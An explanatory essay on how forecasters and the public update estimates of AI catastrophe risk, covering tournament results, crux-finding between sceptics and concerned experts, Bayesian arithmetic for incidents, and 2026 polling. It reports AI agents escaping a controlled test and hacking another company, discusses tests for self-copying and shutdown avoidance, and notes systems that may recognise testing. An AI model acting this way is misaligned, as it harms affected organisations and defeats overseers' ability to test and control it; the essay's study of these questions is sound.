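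Expecting little change also worked well on the settled questions, but it may not work well for AI. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters have to wait a long time to learn whether they were right, and short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find.

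Combining forecasts helped more than picking the right kind of forecaster. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to trust a panel's median over one famous person's forecast. But a median cancels only the mistakes people don't share, and most participants made the same mistake about AI.

### Why fast progress doesn't settle the question of danger

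Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
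| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, though it is less clear by how much. The experts had given each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. All four outcomes happened for much the same reason, the rapid improvement of language models, so together they should count as little more than one piece of evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 3 or 4 to 1 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

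Although the participants expected too little change from some technologies, they expected too much from others, such as clean energy. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been further off at $3.50.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

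It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI's progress must also be underestimating its danger. But an estimate of the danger has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very capable AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose two forecasters both put the chance that very capable AI arrives by 2100 at 50 percent. One puts the chance of a catastrophe if it does at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent, so their overall estimates of the danger are 0.5 and 10 percent. If rapid progress convinces both of them that such AI is certain to arrive by then, their estimates double to 1 and 20 percent. They still disagree by a factor of 20, because a high score in mathematics doesn't show what a very capable system would do or whether people could stop it.

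The XPT participants behaved much like these two forecasters. When the organisers asked them to assume that AI could replace all human labour, both groups raised their estimates of extinction risk, but a wide gap remained between them.

The two parts of the estimate can affect each other, since faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt. A person who was wrong about how quickly AI would learn mathematics may also misunderstand what AI can do, and should reconsider any argument that depended on that understanding. Company leaders who were nearly right about the speed of progress have earned some trust on that subject, but not automatically on whether their products are safe.

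### Looking for a question that would settle the argument

Future events might settle the argument about danger even if old forecasts can't. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics searched for events that would change their minds, in the intensive discussion that followed the XPT. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

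Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Judging a crux requires knowing how likely a person thinks each answer is and what their estimate would be after learning it.

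An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the question is whether safety tests will find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030.

| | Chance that tests find it | Estimate of catastrophe now | If tests find it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 50% | 20% | 24% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 19 | 18.5 | 15.5 |

A person's present estimate has to equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For the sceptic, 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. If the average came to 3 percent, the sceptic would expect to become more worried, and so should be more worried now.

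This rule limits how much any question can be expected to narrow the gap between two people. An outsider who put the chance of finding the ability at 30 percent would expect the gap to shrink from 19 points to 16.4. If both participants had also said 30 percent, the expected gap would have stayed the same, unless one of the answers could make the sceptic the more worried of the two. A good crux therefore has to matter to both people, and they have to assign different probabilities to its possible answers.

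The best question the participants found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the gap by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

This figure is small partly because it is measured in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an informative question whose answer could raise a sceptic's estimate from 1 to 3.4 percent. That would more than triple the estimate but close only 2.4 points of a gap of more than 20.

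The most informative questions for the concerned group were about whether researchers could make AI act as people intend, while the most informative for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from economic effects or progress in most AI abilities, which fits the distinction between progress and danger.

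These preferences came from different starting points. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A single result by 2030 could hardly settle which starting point suits AI better.

Rosenberg and colleagues found more agreement when they asked about a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance that at least one of several very bad outcomes, including a severe fall in human well-being, would occur within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at most mental work by 2100, but the concerned group expected it to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450.

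Many sceptics who gave low estimates of AI risk for this century still found their own numbers worryingly high, and one wrote that for sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk".

Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants expect people they trust to change their minds only after learning something important, but it could also reflect a wish to fit in. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask participants to estimate the risk again after hearing that their peers had changed their estimates, and once more after hearing why. Someone who was relying on their peers' judgment should move back toward their original estimate if the reasons turned out to be poor.

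### What a small accident can reveal

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory, and even a minor accident can provide such a demonstration. Slovic pointed out in *Perception of Risk* that a small accident in an unfamiliar system may alarm the public more than a train crash that kills many people. This greater alarm is sometimes good reasoning, though it can look like a clear case of dread.

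Suppose a railway has had about one crash a year for 50 years. Another crash this year is a tragedy, but it hardly changes what engineers believe about the risk. Then suppose a new type of reactor has been running for a year. Engineers are 95 percent sure that the design is sound, in which case the chance of a small leak is 1 in 1,000 each year. If the design is flawed, the chance is 1 in 10, which is 100 times as high. If a leak occurs, the odds that the design is flawed rise from 5 to 95 to 500 to 95, so the engineers should be 84 percent sure that it is flawed, even if the leak hurt nobody.

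The same calculation can show whether someone has overreacted to news about AI. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent, or odds of 2 to 98. She hears about an incident that she thinks is three times as likely if AI is heading for a catastrophe as if it isn't. The odds become 6 to 98, so her estimate should rise to about 5.8 percent.

If she goes to 20 percent instead, her odds rise from 2:98 to 20:80, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 12. The incident can't have been more than 100 percent likely in a world where AI turns out dangerous, so she can justify that ratio only if she thinks it had at most about an 8 percent chance in a world where AI turns out safe. If she believes such an incident had a 50 percent chance even in the safe world, the ratio can't exceed 2, and she can't reasonably go above about 4 percent.

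A researcher could ask people how surprising an incident would be if AI were safe, and compare the answer with how much the incident changed their estimates of AI risk. People who say it would be inevitable even with safe AI, but raise their estimates tenfold, are probably responding to how it feels. Those who think it would be almost impossible if AI were safe, but don't change their estimates at all, are underreacting to the evidence.

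How far several incidents should raise an estimate depends on whether they are independent. Three independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27 and would raise an estimate of 2 percent to about 36 percent. If all three happened because testers had made the same mistake, they would provide little more evidence than one incident, and the estimate should end up nearer 6 percent.

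### Public opinion after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that AI models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's case, AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and that neither company knew at first.

The incidents show that developers can lose control of AI for a time, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a global catastrophe. Companies often test how well their models can hack, and sooner or later someone will set up a test badly, so such incidents were fairly likely even if AI turns out to be safe. A model that attacks a real company because testers told it the target was simulated is also less worrying than one that identifies the target as real, attacks it anyway and hides what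 it is doing.

Judging whether the disclosures changed public opinion requires knowing the trend before them, and polls differ on that trend. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50 and 52 percent from 2023 to June 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in May 2026. Semafor reported in July that nearly half of adults under 30 took this view.

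Two other polls show no sign that concern fell just before the news. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in late July it found that 63 percent did. But the May answers add up to 100 percent and the July answers to only 89, probably because people could say in July that they weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion in July, the share was also 71 percent.

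The Reuters/Ipsos poll offers the closest comparison. In the four days up to 20 September, 39 percent of 1,277 adults said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure since Ipsos began asking in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4 points (3 × √2), so chance alone could have produced the 3-point rise. August is also an imperfect baseline because some of the news was already out.

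YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

The party gap seems to be fairly new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares its September results with those from 2023. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. These figures don't measure how much of the change followed the disclosures, and YouGov had already found concern about human extinction rising during 2025.

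Liberals and conservatives could have read the same reports about AI, so evidence alone doesn't easily explain why only one group became more worried. The split fits Kahan's view that people adopt beliefs about risk that match their cultural values. But a liberal might have reasoned that a Republican government was less likely to regulate AI companies than the Democratic one of 2023. That would be a belief about the danger, which evidence could support or refute.

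Other news may explain whatever rise there was in September. Sixty-nine percent of Reuters' respondents had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development. Earlier that month, a researcher had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a poll taken after such warnings, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came after a week of them. The midterm election campaign was also under way, and people were arguing about jobs and data centres.

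Pollsters could separate these influences by asking more specific questions. If the incidents caused the rise, worry should have grown more among people who had heard of them, and it should have grown about losing control of AI but not about jobs. If the general mood caused it, every kind of worry should have risen together. Questioning the same people each time would also help, since results from different samples can vary by a few points by chance.

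Even a large rise in reported concern would be hard to check against the arithmetic, because the polls didn't ask for probabilities. Someone who correctly raised their estimate from 2 to 5.8 percent might have answered "somewhat concerned" both times.

### Whether the experts changed their forecasts

In LEAP, the institute's regular survey, panelists give probabilities and answer some questions more than once. In the summer of 2025, the panel forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the panel answered this question again in LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

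| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In the XPT, the superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts had, and they revised their forecasts about twice as much, as people should when correcting a mistake. On one measure, they now expected faster progress than the experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037.

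Most individuals changed their forecasts little. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15 percent raised it by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level. Those who changed little may have already expected most of the year's progress, or they may have been slow to respond to it.

Silver's scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether it will be good or bad. Electricity, for example, changed almost everything without threatening to wipe people out. The eighth, ninth (on catastrophes) and tenth (on benefits) waves also ended before the disclosures. The institute does not appear to have published a later wave about catastrophic risk, so we can't yet tell whether the incidents changed experts' estimates.

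The ninth wave gives a baseline for measuring change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. If the same experts say about 6 percent for 2050 next time, and nothing else important has happened, they will have treated the incidents as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. If they still say 2 percent, they may have ignored the incidents or already expected them. Many probably did expect something similar, since the median expert already thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major accident or attack by 2050.

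An incident can also make a catastrophe less likely by frightening people into taking precautions. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. An expert could therefore conclude from the hacking incidents that AI is harder to control than she had thought, but also that governments will now be more careful, and leave her estimate unchanged.

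The institute can now follow such changes more quickly through its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which publishes a group of AI models' weekly estimates of catastrophic risks. The dashboard opened on 11 September, too late for a clean comparison with the months before the disclosures. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to other kinds of questions. The models also learned from human-written text, so their estimates of AI risk could reproduce people's fear or complacency.

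### What reassuring evidence should do

Anyone who worries more after an incident should worry less after a period without one. Suppose again that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent. She thinks a serious incident has a 60 percent chance of happening this year if AI is heading for a catastrophe and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. An incident would raise her estimate to 5.8 percent. A year without one is half as likely if AI is heading for a catastrophe (40 percent versus 80 percent), so it should lower her estimate to about 1 percent.

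A year without an incident is much weaker evidence of safety if incidents are rare whether or not AI is dangerous. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident is 6 percent if AI is dangerous and 2 percent if it isn't. An incident would still triple the odds that AI is dangerous, but a year without one would lower a person's estimate of the danger only from 2 to 1.9 percent. She can therefore respond strongly to bad news and hardly at all to good news without being biased. But she is biased if she expects dangerous AI to cause an incident every year and then doesn't lower her estimate after several years without one.

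A clean result on a safety test is reassuring to the extent that a dangerous system would have failed, so it should lower concern less if the system might have recognised that it was being tested.

There is some evidence that concern about AI can fall. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought that AI did more harm than good dropped by nine percentage points between 2023 and 2025, a period when many people first used chatbots and no catastrophe happened. People may have learned from safe experience or simply got used to the technology, and the polls can't show which.

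In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent during the eight weeks. A single person who made the same change would be treating the news of those weeks as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three were at least willing to lower their estimates in response to good news, although nobody had planned this as a test of whether they would.

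A proper test would give people a reassuring result and measure how far their estimates fell. The research on nuclear power came close when it gave people a text on the good safety record of reactors. An experiment on AI could show one group a report that five laboratories had looked for a dangerous ability and found it, and show another group the same report except that the laboratories had not found it. Each reader would first say how likely they thought each result was, so that researchers could work out how far that reader's estimate should move.

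The METR question will provide a test of this kind by 2030. The concerned participants expected to worry less if neither METR nor a similar group had found AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by then, and the sceptics expected to worry more if one had. Both groups recorded their estimates in 2023. The institute could survey the same 22 people again and check whose views changed as they had predicted.
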